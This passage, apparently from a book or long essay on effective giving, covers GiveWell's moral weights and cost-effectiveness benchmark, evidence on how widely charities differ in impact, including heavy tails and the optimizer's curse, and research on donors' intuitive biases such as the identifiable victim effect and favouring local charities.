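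Another judgement is that a year of full health counts the same whoever gets it. This is a form of impartiality, but it means that extending the life of someone with a permanent disability adds fewer QALYs than extending the life of someone without one. A planner who only maximised QALYs would therefore save the healthier person first.

Counting years also makes a death count for more the younger the person is. If children could expect to live to 85, a death at birth would count as 85 DALYs and a death at five as 80. Many people would rank the death at five as worse, and GiveWell does too.

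### Weighing a life against income

A donor can't use years of health to compare bed nets with cash for poor families, because cash mainly raises income. GiveWell compares them using moral weights, numbers for how much each outcome is worth. It assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. It uses a doubling rather than a fixed sum because an extra $300 matters far more to someone living on $2 a day than to an American on an average salary.

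GiveWell (2025) lists the other weights. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3. Preventing a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. In the Nigerian model, the average for children under five is 116.

GiveWell assigns a weight of 30 to curing a lifetime of clubfoot, so curing five children counts for 150. Preventing the death of a child aged between one and four counts for 127. If the two cost the same, a donor using these weights would cure the five children, though many people would save the one child's life.

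The weights have changed several times. For years they came mainly from GiveWell's staff, who each proposed a set. In early 2019 the weights from this method were 48 for averting a child's death and 85 for an adult's. GiveWell then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued saving lives more, relative to income, than the staff had, and they valued young children's lives above adults'. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust the weights by age.

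Each group has a weakness. The staff and donors know little about living on $2 a day, and GiveWell describes the donors as not very diverse. The people in Ghana and Kenya know much more about it, but many of them rejected the question. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports a new round of surveys in Kenya and India in 2025. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said they would choose saving one more child over any number of cash transfers. Taken literally, this means that a life is worth infinitely more than income, so GiveWell couldn't fund any programme to raise incomes while children were dying. It might also mean that people don't like putting a price on a child's life when a researcher asks them to.

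Governments also assign a dollar value to life. Economists look at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or ask people what they would pay to be safer. If people want $500 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the "value of a statistical life" is $500 × 10,000, or $5 million. GiveWell (2017) found that, in such estimates, a healthy year is often worth two to three times as much as doubling someone's income for a year. GiveWell's figure of 2.3 falls within this range, although the estimates drew on little research on poor countries.

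Other evaluators have tried different methods. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* values both income and lives in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs, which come from people's ratings of their life satisfaction. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* describes a mixture of methods, including deferring to GiveWell and to Open Philanthropy, another large funder. Founders Pledge's agreement with GiveWell is therefore only partly independent evidence.

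GiveWell remains dissatisfied with its weights. It writes in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that they lack a fully clear rationale and that its own staff disagree about them. It offers donors a spreadsheet where they can enter their own weights. The choice of weights matters more for some comparisons than for others. Halving the value of a life relative to income would reduce the main benefits of the Nigerian nets by about a third, since 70 per cent of those benefits are averted deaths. The nets would still do much better than GiveWell's standard for cash, but some income-raising programmes that GiveWell now turns down would become good enough to fund.

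### How GiveWell uses its benchmark

Once every outcome has a value in the same unit, GiveWell can compare grants by the units they produce per dollar. It expresses the result as a multiple of a benchmark, the good that cash does by letting very poor people buy more. The calculation assumes someone who lives on $2.15 a day at 2017 international prices. According to GiveWell, the benchmark produces about 0.003 units per dollar, so doubling such a person's consumption for a year costs roughly $330.

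For the Nigerian grant, for example, averting about 170 deaths at 116 units each comes to about 19,700 units per $1 million, compared with about 3,000 for the benchmark. Using unrounded figures, GiveWell values averting the young children's deaths alone at six times the benchmark. This is half of the main benefits, so together they come to twelve times the benchmark, and the adjustments raise this to fifteen.

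GiveWell funds a programme only if its estimated good per dollar is at least a set multiple of the benchmark. This minimum depends partly on how much money GiveWell expects to have. It was eight times the benchmark when GiveWell approved the Nigerian grant, and has been six times since May 2026. With the lower death rate of 0.34 per cent, the Nigerian nets would score about seven, which is enough to pass now but would not have been in 2024. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to decide whether a programme meets the minimum. When two programmes have similar scores, it relies more on other things, such as each charity's track record.

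Until November 2025, GiveWell's benchmark was the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households. In 2024, GiveWell concluded from new research that this programme does three to four times as much good as it had previously estimated. A year later, GiveWell kept the benchmark at roughly the earlier, lower value but stopped defining it as GiveDirectly's programme. A programme at "six times the benchmark" therefore does only one and a half to two times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash, by GiveWell's current estimates.

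The common unit also makes the choice in Boston more precise. Spending $12,500 on the Nigerian nets, at fifteen times the benchmark, produces about 560 units. Each healthy year counts for 2.3 units, so to match the nets, the superhero adventure would have to do as much good as giving people about 240 extra years of full health. A donor can reject GiveWell's weights, but would need very different ones to conclude that the wish does more good.

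### GiveWell's totals for 2025

GiveWell published its results for the year to January 2026 in an August 2026 post, *GiveWell's 2025 Metrics and Impact*. It raised $616 million, directed $427 million to programmes in 32 countries, and estimated that those programmes would save about 86,000 lives. It raised more than it directed because it now funds most of each year's grants with money it already has when the year begins.

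The dollar figures record sums of money, but the 86,000 deaths averted were estimated with models like the Nigerian one rather than counted. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, the estimate covers only grants for which lower mortality was a primary goal. Dividing $427 million by 86,000 gives about $5,000, but this is not the cost of saving a life, because some of the money went to research and to programmes with other aims.

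GiveWell (2019) also keeps a running total, last updated in October 2026. It expects the money it directed from 2009 to 2025 to avert more than 430,000 deaths. The estimate for the early years is less precise because GiveWell hasn't gone back to calculate the effect of individual grants from before 2020. The totals will probably grow quickly, as GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion in grants in 2026.

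### Overheads and other measures that leave out results

Many donors judge a charity by its overheads, the share of its budget that goes on administration and fundraising. The figure is easy to find and compare, but it doesn't measure what the spending achieves. Suppose one charity has overheads of 5 per cent and saves a life for every $50,000 it spends on its programme, while another has overheads of 30 per cent and saves a life for every $5,000. With $100,000 each, the first saves about two people and the second saves fourteen.

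Very high overheads can still be a warning of waste or fraud, but a sound estimate of cost-effectiveness already includes them, because it divides the results by everything the charity spent to get them. Some overheads also make the results better. GiveWell's own operating expenses of $23 million are an example, although they bought no malaria nets. The Against Malaria Foundation surveys households 9, 18 and 27 months after handing out nets. If it counted the surveys as administration, it could improve its overhead ratio by cancelling them, but GiveWell would then know less about how long the nets last.

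A charity's results can also vary from place to place, which a single overhead ratio doesn't show. In March 2024 GiveWell made two grants to Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season. GiveWell estimated that the medicine would save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

The price of what a charity delivers can mislead donors too, as GiveWell's averages for 2022 to 2024 show:

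| Programme | Cost of each item | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Vaccinating an extra infant costs more than twenty times as much as providing a net, but the vaccination programme saves a life for less. GiveWell rounds the average cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because its models aren't precise enough to show smaller differences, and it doesn't treat the programme with the lowest average as the best place for the next donation. Some charity-rating sites have begun to look at results as well. Charity Navigator, an American site that became known for rating charities on their finances, now has a list called *Cost-Effective Organizations Saving Lives Globally*.

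## How much charities differ

The argument for measured giving starts from the claim that some charities do far more good per dollar than others. Most of the evidence comes from global health, and Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, used it to make the best-known case. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) compares two ways to spend $40,000 on fighting blindness. The whole sum would train one guide dog in the United States and teach a blind person to work with it. It could instead pay for operations in Africa on people with trachoma, an infection that turns the eyelids inwards until the lashes scrape the eye. Ord put the cost at less than $20 per patient cured, so the same money would cure more than 2,000 people. If everyone's sight matters equally, buying the dog wastes about 99.95 per cent of the good the money could have done.

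Ord admits that the example is unrealistic, because officials who set health budgets rarely choose between American and African patients. For choices they do face, Ord uses the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 reference work by the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. It estimates how many DALYs each of 108 health interventions averts per $1,000, where an intervention is a type of treatment or prevention, such as distributing condoms.

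Five of the interventions deal with HIV and AIDS. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that people with AIDS often get, does the least good per dollar. Antiretroviral drugs do 50 times as much. Preventing transmission from mother to child does five times as much as the drugs. Condoms do about twice as much as preventing that transmission, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers does about twice as much as condoms. The education does 1,400 times as much good per dollar as the surgery.

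The interventions on the full list range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The same money would do 15,000 times as much good in the best intervention as in the worst, and 60 times as much as in the median one. Ord grants that the real range may be narrower, but if the best intervention were a tenth as effective as estimated and the worst ten times as effective, the best would still do 150 times as much good as the worst.

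### Heavy tails

In Ord's data, a funder who spent equally on all 108 interventions would get 80 per cent of the benefit from the best fifth of them. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, because a few people have thousands of times as much as the typical person and own a large share of the total. Adult heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

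Cost-effectiveness probably has this shape because it is the product of several factors, as in GiveWell's calculation for nets. Suppose interventions vary threefold in each of four ways: the cost of reaching a person, the risk that person faces, how much of the risk the intervention removes, and how long the protection lasts. An intervention best in all four ways does 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much good per dollar as one worst in all four. Multiplying many unrelated factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve.

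The forum post *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* argues for an even heavier tail, using 93 interventions from the third edition of the same reference work. On the fitted power-law curve, interventions ten times as good are only about 13 times as rare. However, a log-normal curve fits the data equally well. Errors in the estimates also make the tail look heavier than it is. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of nearly three, interventions ten times as good are about 60 times as rare.

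When a few charities do far more good than most, the choice of charity can matter much more than a modest change in the amount given. A donor who adds a fifth to a $1,000 gift does at most a fifth more good, while one who moves the original $1,000 from the median intervention to one of the top 2.5 per cent does about 50 times as much, on the 2006 figures.

That comparison flatters the careful donor, though. Someone who chose at random would sometimes hit on one of the best interventions, and so would do as much good on average as the mean intervention, which averts 23 DALYs per $1,000. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) compares the top 2.5 per cent with both the median and the mean in several fields:

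| Field | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, 2006 data | 52 times | 11 times |
| Health in poor countries, third edition | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| Social policy in the US | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |
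| Education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

The last column cannot go above 40, because the top 2.5 per cent would average 40 times the mean if they did all the good. The American row leaves out the 19 per cent of programmes that made people worse off. British education is an exception to the pattern, perhaps because its figures cover few interventions and mostly combine many studies of each, which removes some of the noise.

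### Errors at the top of the list

In 2011 GiveWell tried to reproduce one of the most impressive figures in the 2006 data, an estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per DALY averted. That made deworming the second-best intervention, behind hygiene promotion. After months of correspondence with six researchers, GiveWell obtained the original spreadsheet. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five mistakes in it, which together made deworming look almost 100 times more cost-effective than it was. The corrected cost was $326.43 per DALY, or about 3 DALYs per $1,000, which is below the median of 5.

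Nearly all the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, the cognitive impairment that roundworm can cause. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only about 5 per cent of them did. It also assigned the number of cases meant for a million children to about 209,000. Two disability weights were swapped in the published tables, so the impairment had a weight of 0.463, not far below blindness at 0.6, instead of 0.024. Taken literally, the spreadsheet implied that roundworm caused 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American schoolchildren, compared with the official estimate of 31,000.

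GiveWell thought the corrected figure understated deworming's cost-effectiveness, partly because it left out long-term effects, and put the cost at $30 to $80 per DALY. On that estimate, deworming is better than the median intervention but far from the top of the list. GiveWell did not have enough information to check the other 107 interventions in the same way. Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* argues that the data are still good evidence of a heavy tail but not of exact ratios. The similar pattern in other fields supports the existence of a heavy tail, although errors could exaggerate the tail in those data too.

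### The optimizer's curse

Errors in estimates matter most at the top of a ranking. Charities that an evaluator has overestimated move up the list, so the charity with the highest estimate is probably less effective than estimated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the true effectiveness of charities is log-normal. Each charity's score is the power of ten that separates it from the typical charity, so 0 means typical, 1 means ten times as good and 2 means 100 times as good. Suppose also that the true scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of charities between a third as good and three times as good as the typical one. If the evaluator's errors have the same mean and standard deviation, about two-thirds of the estimates are right to within a factor of three.

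One charity now gets a measured score of 2. To find the best estimate of its true score, multiply the measured score by the share of the variation that comes from real differences between charities:

2 × 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1

A charity that an evaluator estimates to be 100 times as good as the typical one is probably about ten times as good. Only one charity in about 30,000 is 100 times as good, while one in 44 is at least ten times as good. The evaluator is therefore much more likely to have found a very good charity and overestimated it tenfold than to have found one that is 100 times as good and measured it correctly.

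The median estimate is that the top-scoring charity does ten times as much good as the typical charity, with about a two-thirds chance that the true ratio is between 4 and 23. The mean estimate is higher, at about 14, because of the heavy tail. For the same reason, a donor who picks a charity at random does about twice as much good on average as one who gives to the typical charity. The top-scoring charity therefore does about seven times as much good as a random choice.

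Better measurement weakens the curse. With errors half as large, a measured score of 2 would mean the charity was probably about 40 times as good as the typical one. With errors twice as large, it would probably be only 2.5 times as good. A charity with a careful estimate of 30 times, which shrinks to about 15, is therefore probably better than one with a rough estimate of 100 times.

Something like this happened to bed nets. In the 2006 data, they averted 90 DALYs per $1,000. Counting each life saved as 30 DALYs, 80,000 Hours calculates that GiveWell's 2022 estimate was equivalent to about 6, barely above the old median of 5. Some of the fall happened because funders had already taken the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to the early estimate being inaccurate. The 2006 list therefore can't show how much better nets are than the alternatives. Nets may still be better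 than the typical intervention, since nobody has checked typical interventions as thoroughly, and GiveWell finds that its estimates tend to become less favorable the longer it works on them.

Past results can also exaggerate the differences a donor could have foreseen. If one of 1,000 lottery tickets wins, the tickets turn out to have very different values, but they were all equally good buys beforehand. After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the best 2.5 per cent of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times better than the mean, and that the lower end is more likely. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of experts in global poverty, whose median estimate was that the best charity is 100 times as effective as the average one. Part of the gap between the two estimates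 may come from wording, because the survey asked about the single best charity and did not say whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

### Guide dogs again

Ord's other comparison, between guide dogs and trachoma surgery, also has problems. Singer repeated it in a 2013 TED talk, saying that it costs $20 to $50 to cure someone blind from trachoma. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), a forum post, pointed out that blindness from trachoma is irreversible, so surgery can only prevent it. Singer replied in the comments that "preventing" would have been the right word.

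The price is also uncertain. Ord started from a cost of $7.14 per operation and a success rate of 77 per cent, which comes to about $18.50 for both eyes. But a successful operation corrects the eyelid, and some patients would never have gone blind even without surgery. The post cites a GiveWell calculation in which 6 to 20 successful operations, at $20 to $60 each, prevent one case of blindness, for a total of $120 to $1,200 per case. An infectious disease doctor who is married to Ord replied that the number of operations was probably closer to two than to ten, and was comfortable with a figure of about $100.

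If preventing a case of blindness costs $100, the $40,000 price of a guide dog would prevent 400 cases. Singer also quoted GiveWell's very rough estimate that cataract surgery costs $1,000 for each severe visual impairment it reverses, so the same money would reverse 40. *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* estimates that preventing a case of blindness with vitamin A supplements costs about $3,000, so the same money would prevent about 13 cases.

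Some corrections widen the gap. The British charity Guide Dogs spent £73.9 million on its guide dog services in 2023 and trained 469 new dogs, which the Happier Lives Institute works out at nearly $200,000 per dog, five times Ord's figure. A guide dog also doesn't restore sight, so preventing a case of blindness surely does more good than providing a dog. The money almost certainly goes much further on eye care in poor countries, but a ratio in the tens or hundreds is easier to defend than 2,000.

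### From interventions to whole charities

Ord's data describe interventions rather than the charities that donors give to. Two charities can carry out the same intervention with different skill, though 80,000 Hours suspects that competent ones differ only by a factor of about two. Where they work can matter more, since the death rate from malaria is about 50 times as high in Burkina Faso as in India.

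Large charities also run many programmes at once (Oxfam reported 727 in 2023), which makes them more alike. A charity that spread its money evenly over the interventions in the 2006 data would avert 23 DALYs per $1,000, over four times as many as the median intervention but only about a tenth as many as the best interventions.

Until recently, nobody had compared many charities directly. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025), in *Giving to others*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, collected evaluations that used WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point gain on a ten-point scale of well-being, for one person for one year. The most recent version, the Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026), covers 24 charities and excludes those that mainly save lives. Pure Earth's campaign against lead exposure in Ghana has the lowest cost per WELLBY, at $9.49.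 It is 916 times as cost-effective as the lowest-ranked charity, Football Beyond Borders, which offers British pupils football, tutoring and counselling at $8,691 per WELLBY.

The evidence for both figures is thin. The estimate for Pure Earth relies on studies that followed people over time but could not prove that lead caused the harm. The estimate for Football Beyond Borders relies on 153 pupils whom researchers matched with similar children. Comparing the highest estimate with the lowest also makes the optimizer's curse worse, because chance probably raised one and lowered the other. The estimates came from four evaluators, which chose charities differently. The Happier Lives Institute sought out outstanding charities, while the others mostly assessed British ones that had asked for an evaluation or were convenient to study. Plant and colleagues found that the best charity within any one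 evaluator's results was between 5 and 44 times as cost-effective as the worst.

Comparing groups of charities is safer, but the result depends a lot on the kind of average used. In 2025 the chapter reported that the top five charities were 142 times as cost-effective as those in Britain, based on the average cost of a WELLBY. The institute now gives a ratio of 66, using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the most expensive charities. It is more useful for a donor to compare what the same donation would achieve in each group. On the institute's current figures, $1,000 split equally among the fifteen British charities would produce about 2.6 WELLBYs, and $1,000 split equally among the top five would produce about 59. That ratio, about 22, is lower because a few of the British charities are quite cost-effective and would produce most of their group's WELLBYs.

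All of the top five work in poor countries, where the same service often costs much less. The charity StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy in Uganda for about $45 a person, while the British health service spends around $1,200 on a course of talking therapy. In the 80,000 Hours comparison, even the best 2.5 per cent of British public health programmes produce fewer healthy years for the same money than the average intervention in poor countries.

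The Happier Lives Institute guesses that the best charities are 1,000 times better than standard ones. It bases this partly on its rough calculations for guide dogs and homelessness, in which a WELLBY costs between $20,000 and $41,000. It expects these numbers to "move around quite a bit on closer examination".

### Side effects

In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), Brian Tomasik accepts that charities differ but thinks comparisons like these leave too much out. A health charity saves lives, but it also trains staff, contributes to research and makes donors more interested in global health. A charity that is far better at its main task is unlikely to be better by the same factor at everything else.

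In Tomasik's example, charity A produces 1,000 units of good per dollar through its main work, and charity B produces 1. Each also has three kinds of side effect, worth 10, 40 and −20 for A and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for B. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times as good as B rather than 1,000 times.

Tomasik adds that an outstanding charity can usually find other funders, which reduces the difference that one more donation makes. People recruited to one cause may also move on to another. If 5 per cent of the people whom a charity draws into a minor cause move on to a major one, recruiting directly for the major cause can be at most about 20 times as valuable. Overall, Tomasik guesses that many charities differ in effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and charities in the same field by a factor of less than about five.

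*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a blog post, replies that indirect effects may multiply the direct ones instead of adding to them. If each charity's total impact is its direct impact times some unknown factor, a thousandfold difference in direct impact between two charities produces a thousandfold difference in total impact. This holds only if the factor is about the same on average for both charities and doesn't depend on the size of the direct impact.

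Each model seems to fit some effects. A child who survives malaria may grow up to earn money and support a family, and such benefits increase with the number of children saved. Staff experience may depend much more on the size of a charity's budget. Effects of this second kind can shrink even moderate differences. If two charities do 10 and 1 units of direct good per dollar and each adds 2 units through side effects, the ratio falls from 10 to 4. But the numbers in Tomasik's example are invented, and A's lead shrinks so much only because B's side effects are worth six times as much as its main work. A donor would need some reason to believe that a real charity's side effects are so large compared with its main work.

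### How large a difference the argument needs

If one charity is three times as effective as another, choosing it does as much good as tripling a gift to the other. It would still be the better choice even with a fair amount of error in the estimates, so the argument for measured giving doesn't depend on a ratio in the thousands.

Within a single field, the difference may sometimes be too small to justify switching charities. The range of 3 to 10 times compares the best interventions with a random choice, and most donors don't choose at random. 80,000 Hours notes that a donor who could use common sense to avoid the worse half would already do about twice as much good as the mean. Measurement would then improve their giving by a factor of only 1.5 to 5. At the lower end, a donor who loves a particular charity might reasonably stay with it, and for British schools the gain could be even smaller.

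The premise is much more secure for donors in rich countries who are willing to give abroad. The best charities in poor countries do about 22 times as much good per dollar as a mix of British ones, even using the average most favorable to the British charities. If luck in the estimates and neglected side effects account for three-quarters of that ratio, it is still more than five. The Boston donor choosing between a wish in Massachusetts and nets in Africa faces this kind of choice.

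## How people choose charities by intuition

Few donors compare charities before they give. In a survey of 3,000 American donors, 33 per cent said they researched the charities they considered, and only 9 per cent said they gave on the basis of evidence about which charity was more effective. The second premise of the argument for measured giving is that intuition doesn't lead the other donors to the best charities. Testing this premise requires finding out what influences donors' intuition.

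*The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, a 2021 review by Caviola, Schubert and Greene, divides the causes of ineffective giving into two kinds. Motivational causes are things donors want from a gift other than results, such as a connection with the people it helps. Epistemic causes are false beliefs and gaps in knowledge, which mislead donors who do want results.

*The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) found that people give ineffectively both because of mistaken beliefs and because of their preferences. A donor who wants to save as many children as possible, but believes that all charities do this about equally well, would switch charities on learning the facts. Facts alone won't move a donor who already knows that the nets would save two children and still prefers to pay for the wish.

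### Charity as a matter of taste

Many people think choosing a charity is a matter of personal taste, much like choosing a restaurant. In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 126 people at an American university how far different choices should depend on personal taste rather than objective measures. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant purely taste, charities scored 4.9 and restaurants 4.7. Works of art scored higher, at 5.7, while investments scored 3.7 and medical treatments 3.4.

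A second experiment tested whether people would recommend a charity they thought less effective. The 404 participants read about Mary, who was choosing between two charities. For $100, one could feed five children in Africa for a month, and the other could give one homeless person in Mary's community two hours of job training. Participants rated the African charity more effective regardless of which group Mary felt connected to. They favoured it when she felt a connection with people in poor countries, but thought she should give locally when she felt a connection with the local community.

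In the second case, however, participants believed only weakly that the African charity would do the most good. Their average answer was 4.55 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 meant that it definitely would. Some may have recommended the local charity because they thought it did about as much good.

Berman and colleagues then asked 401 participants to imagine either donating $250 or investing it, using a website that scored 18 options for effectiveness or financial return. About half of the investors chose the top-scoring option, but only 32 per cent of the donors did. Donors were no more sceptical about the scores than investors, and were slightly more likely to agree that objective ratings were possible. They seemed to choose differently because they gave more weight to their own preferences.

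The donors took some account of the ratings, since their average choice ranked about fourth out of 18, while random choices would have averaged between ninth and tenth. The scores also made the differences look small. Every option scored between 70 and 100, so the worst seemed at least 70 per cent as good as the best, whereas real charities can differ tenfold or more. In another experiment with 403 people, a wider range of scores made both donors and investors more likely to choose the best option, although donors still did so less often than investors.

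People also use results more when they feel responsible for other people's money. In a fourth experiment, 419 participants in Britain chose which department of a medical research centre should receive some money. When they saw the departments' ratings (92 for arthritis research, 86 for heart disease and 74 for cancer), participants who imagined being the centre's president chose higher-rated departments than those who imagined being a private donor. Without the ratings, the two groups made similar choices.

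In the last of the five main experiments, 227 people judged a man who had funded either the best-rated or the worst-rated department. Funding the worst-rated department lowered their rating of his decision by 1.8 points out of 7 if he was the president, but by only 0.7 if he was a donor.

Nearly all of these choices were hypothetical. Berman and colleagues expect feelings to matter even more in real life, because real appeals are more vivid than the descriptions in their studies, but their main experiments can't confirm this. The results do show that better information alone would not make everyone choose charities by effectiveness, because many people think a donor, unlike a president, is entitled to choose a less effective option.

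### One named victim

The most famous claim about intuitive giving is that people give more to one named person than to a larger group described by statistics. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. The standard example is Baby Jessica, a child trapped in a well in Texas, who received more than $700,000 in donations. At GiveWell's current average cost per life saved with malaria nets, that amount would save about 127 lives.

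*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) tested the effect with real money. Participants in its four studies earned $5 for completing a survey about their use of technology, according to *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab. The researchers then compared donations to an identifiable victim with donations to statistical victims. They also taught some participants about the effect to see whether this would correct it. These participants gave less to the identifiable victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell, and thinking carefully seemed to have reduced their sympathy for the one child without increasing it for the others.

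FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt by Maier and colleagues to replicate the 2007 work. Whether the victim was identifiable explained almost none of the variation in donations, and the upper bound of the confidence interval was only 0.3 per cent.

A second replication also failed. In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people give more when a single victim is identified, but not when a group is. Other researchers repeated one of their studies with 1,835 Americans, who read about either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate towards a life-saving drug. The average was about $3 in every version. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, because many participants offered the full amount.

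The effect remains small when the experiments are pooled. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, so identification explained a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The three largest experiments found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants in which the correlation was 0.004.

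Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for this bias and got a correlation of 0.002. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a researcher's post on the Replication Index blog, objects that this type of correction pulls estimates towards zero, so a figure near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect. The objection seems fair, but the large experiments found almost no effect without any such correction.

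Identifying a victim may still change what people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a set of experiments published in 2024, found that pictures and descriptions of a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one experiment, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer produced stronger emotions than a description of a hospital's work, but smaller donations.

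These experiments mostly measure how much people give in response to a single appeal. They provide less evidence about which of two charities a donor would choose, and a moving story could still affect that choice. But nobody can assume that the story of the four-year-old superhero on Make-A-Wish's fact sheet raises more money than the statistics printed beside it.

### Recipients close to home

The evidence that people prefer to help their compatriots is much better. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies that Baron and Szymanska published in 2011. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before they collected any data. The original studies had about 80 participants each, while Chan and Feldman recruited 1,403 Americans, or about 350 per study.

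Participants divided money between a charity for children in their own country and one for children elsewhere. As in the original studies, they gave more to the children at home. The effect was 0.52 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as medium. Chan and Feldman also cite an experiment by James and Zagefka in which people were willing to give about 30 per cent more to flood victims from their own country than to those from a fictional one.

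The failed replication of Kogut and Ritov's study contains similar evidence. Some participants learned that the sick children were American and others that they were Russian. Those who learned the children were Russian offered less, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

False beliefs reinforce this preference. Caviola, Schubert and Greene report that people tend to overestimate the effectiveness of local charities. A donor in Boston may therefore support a Massachusetts charity out of loyalty, because it seems more effective, or both. The experiments can't settle whether loyalty is a good reason, which is a moral question. They do show that the intuitions of donors in rich countries tend to favour rich countries over the places where money achieves most.

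### What people believe about the best charities

People often say they care about effectiveness. According to Giving What We Can's *The general population cares more about effective giving than you might think* (2024), 79 per cent of respondents to an Australian survey thought effective giving should be the norm. But people who believe charities hardly differ have little reason to compare them.

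The researchers who asked 45 experts on global poverty how far charities differ put similar questions to ordinary people. They asked about two charities that help the world's poorest people, one with the highest cost-effectiveness and one with average cost-effectiveness, measured in lives saved. The median answers were:

| Group | Number of people | Best charity compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
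| American public | 168 | 1.5 to 2 times, depending on the wording |
| Students in Oxford | 200 | 2 times |
| Members of the effective altruism community | 861 | 50 times |
| Experts | 45 | 100 times |

The experts disagreed among themselves, but most gave much higher ratios than the public did. Three-quarters of the experts gave a ratio of at least 14, while three-quarters of the people in each of the first two groups gave about 4 or less.

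Later surveys also produced low estimates. The *Survey of Australians on Giving Effectively* questioned 1,059 people in May 2024, who thought the best global health programme was 1.44 times as effective as the average one. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) asked 1,999 Americans about charities of every kind, and about happiness rather than lives saved. Their median estimate was that the best charity was three times as effective as the average one.

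How wrong these answers are depends on the true ratio. The Happier Lives Institute says that people underestimate it by a factor of over 300, based on its own rough guess that the ratio is 1,000. If the right figure is instead about 22, the ratio between the institute's top charities and a mix of British ones, the public's answer of about three is too low by a factor of seven. Within a single field, 80,000 Hours thinks that the best interventions may be only three times better than the mean, which would make an answer of three about right.

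The public's beliefs about the cost of saving a life are more clearly wrong. The median American in the first survey thought the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. GiveWell's estimate for the best charities was about $2,000 at the time, and is higher now. Caviola, Schubert and Greene suggest that people imagine the effectiveness of charities varying like adult height, with most close to the average. Someone who thinks almost any charity can save a life for about $150 has no reason to expect another to be much better.

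Correcting the ratio changes some people's choices. In another experiment by the team that surveyed the experts, participants could give an imaginary $100 entirely to the better of two charities, or split it, with $60 going to the better one and $40 to the other. When they learned that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38 per cent gave it everything. When the ratio was 100, 56 per cent did, and the other 44 per cent still gave $40 to the less effective charity.

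Some people who split their gifts between charities misunderstand the arithmetic, while others know that splitting does less good. In one of the studies that Chan and Feldman later repeated, Baron and Szymanska asked participants which division of the money was right and which was most efficient. The answers differed, so at least some participants understood that splitting was less efficient and wanted to do it anyway. Chan and Feldman also found that people gave something to the less efficient charity.

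Donors also have trouble with probability. Many think a charity certain to save one life is more effective than one with a 10 per cent chance of saving 100. The second would save ten lives on average, so it has the higher expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A donor who accepted this could still prefer to save one life for certain.

### Why donors dislike overheads

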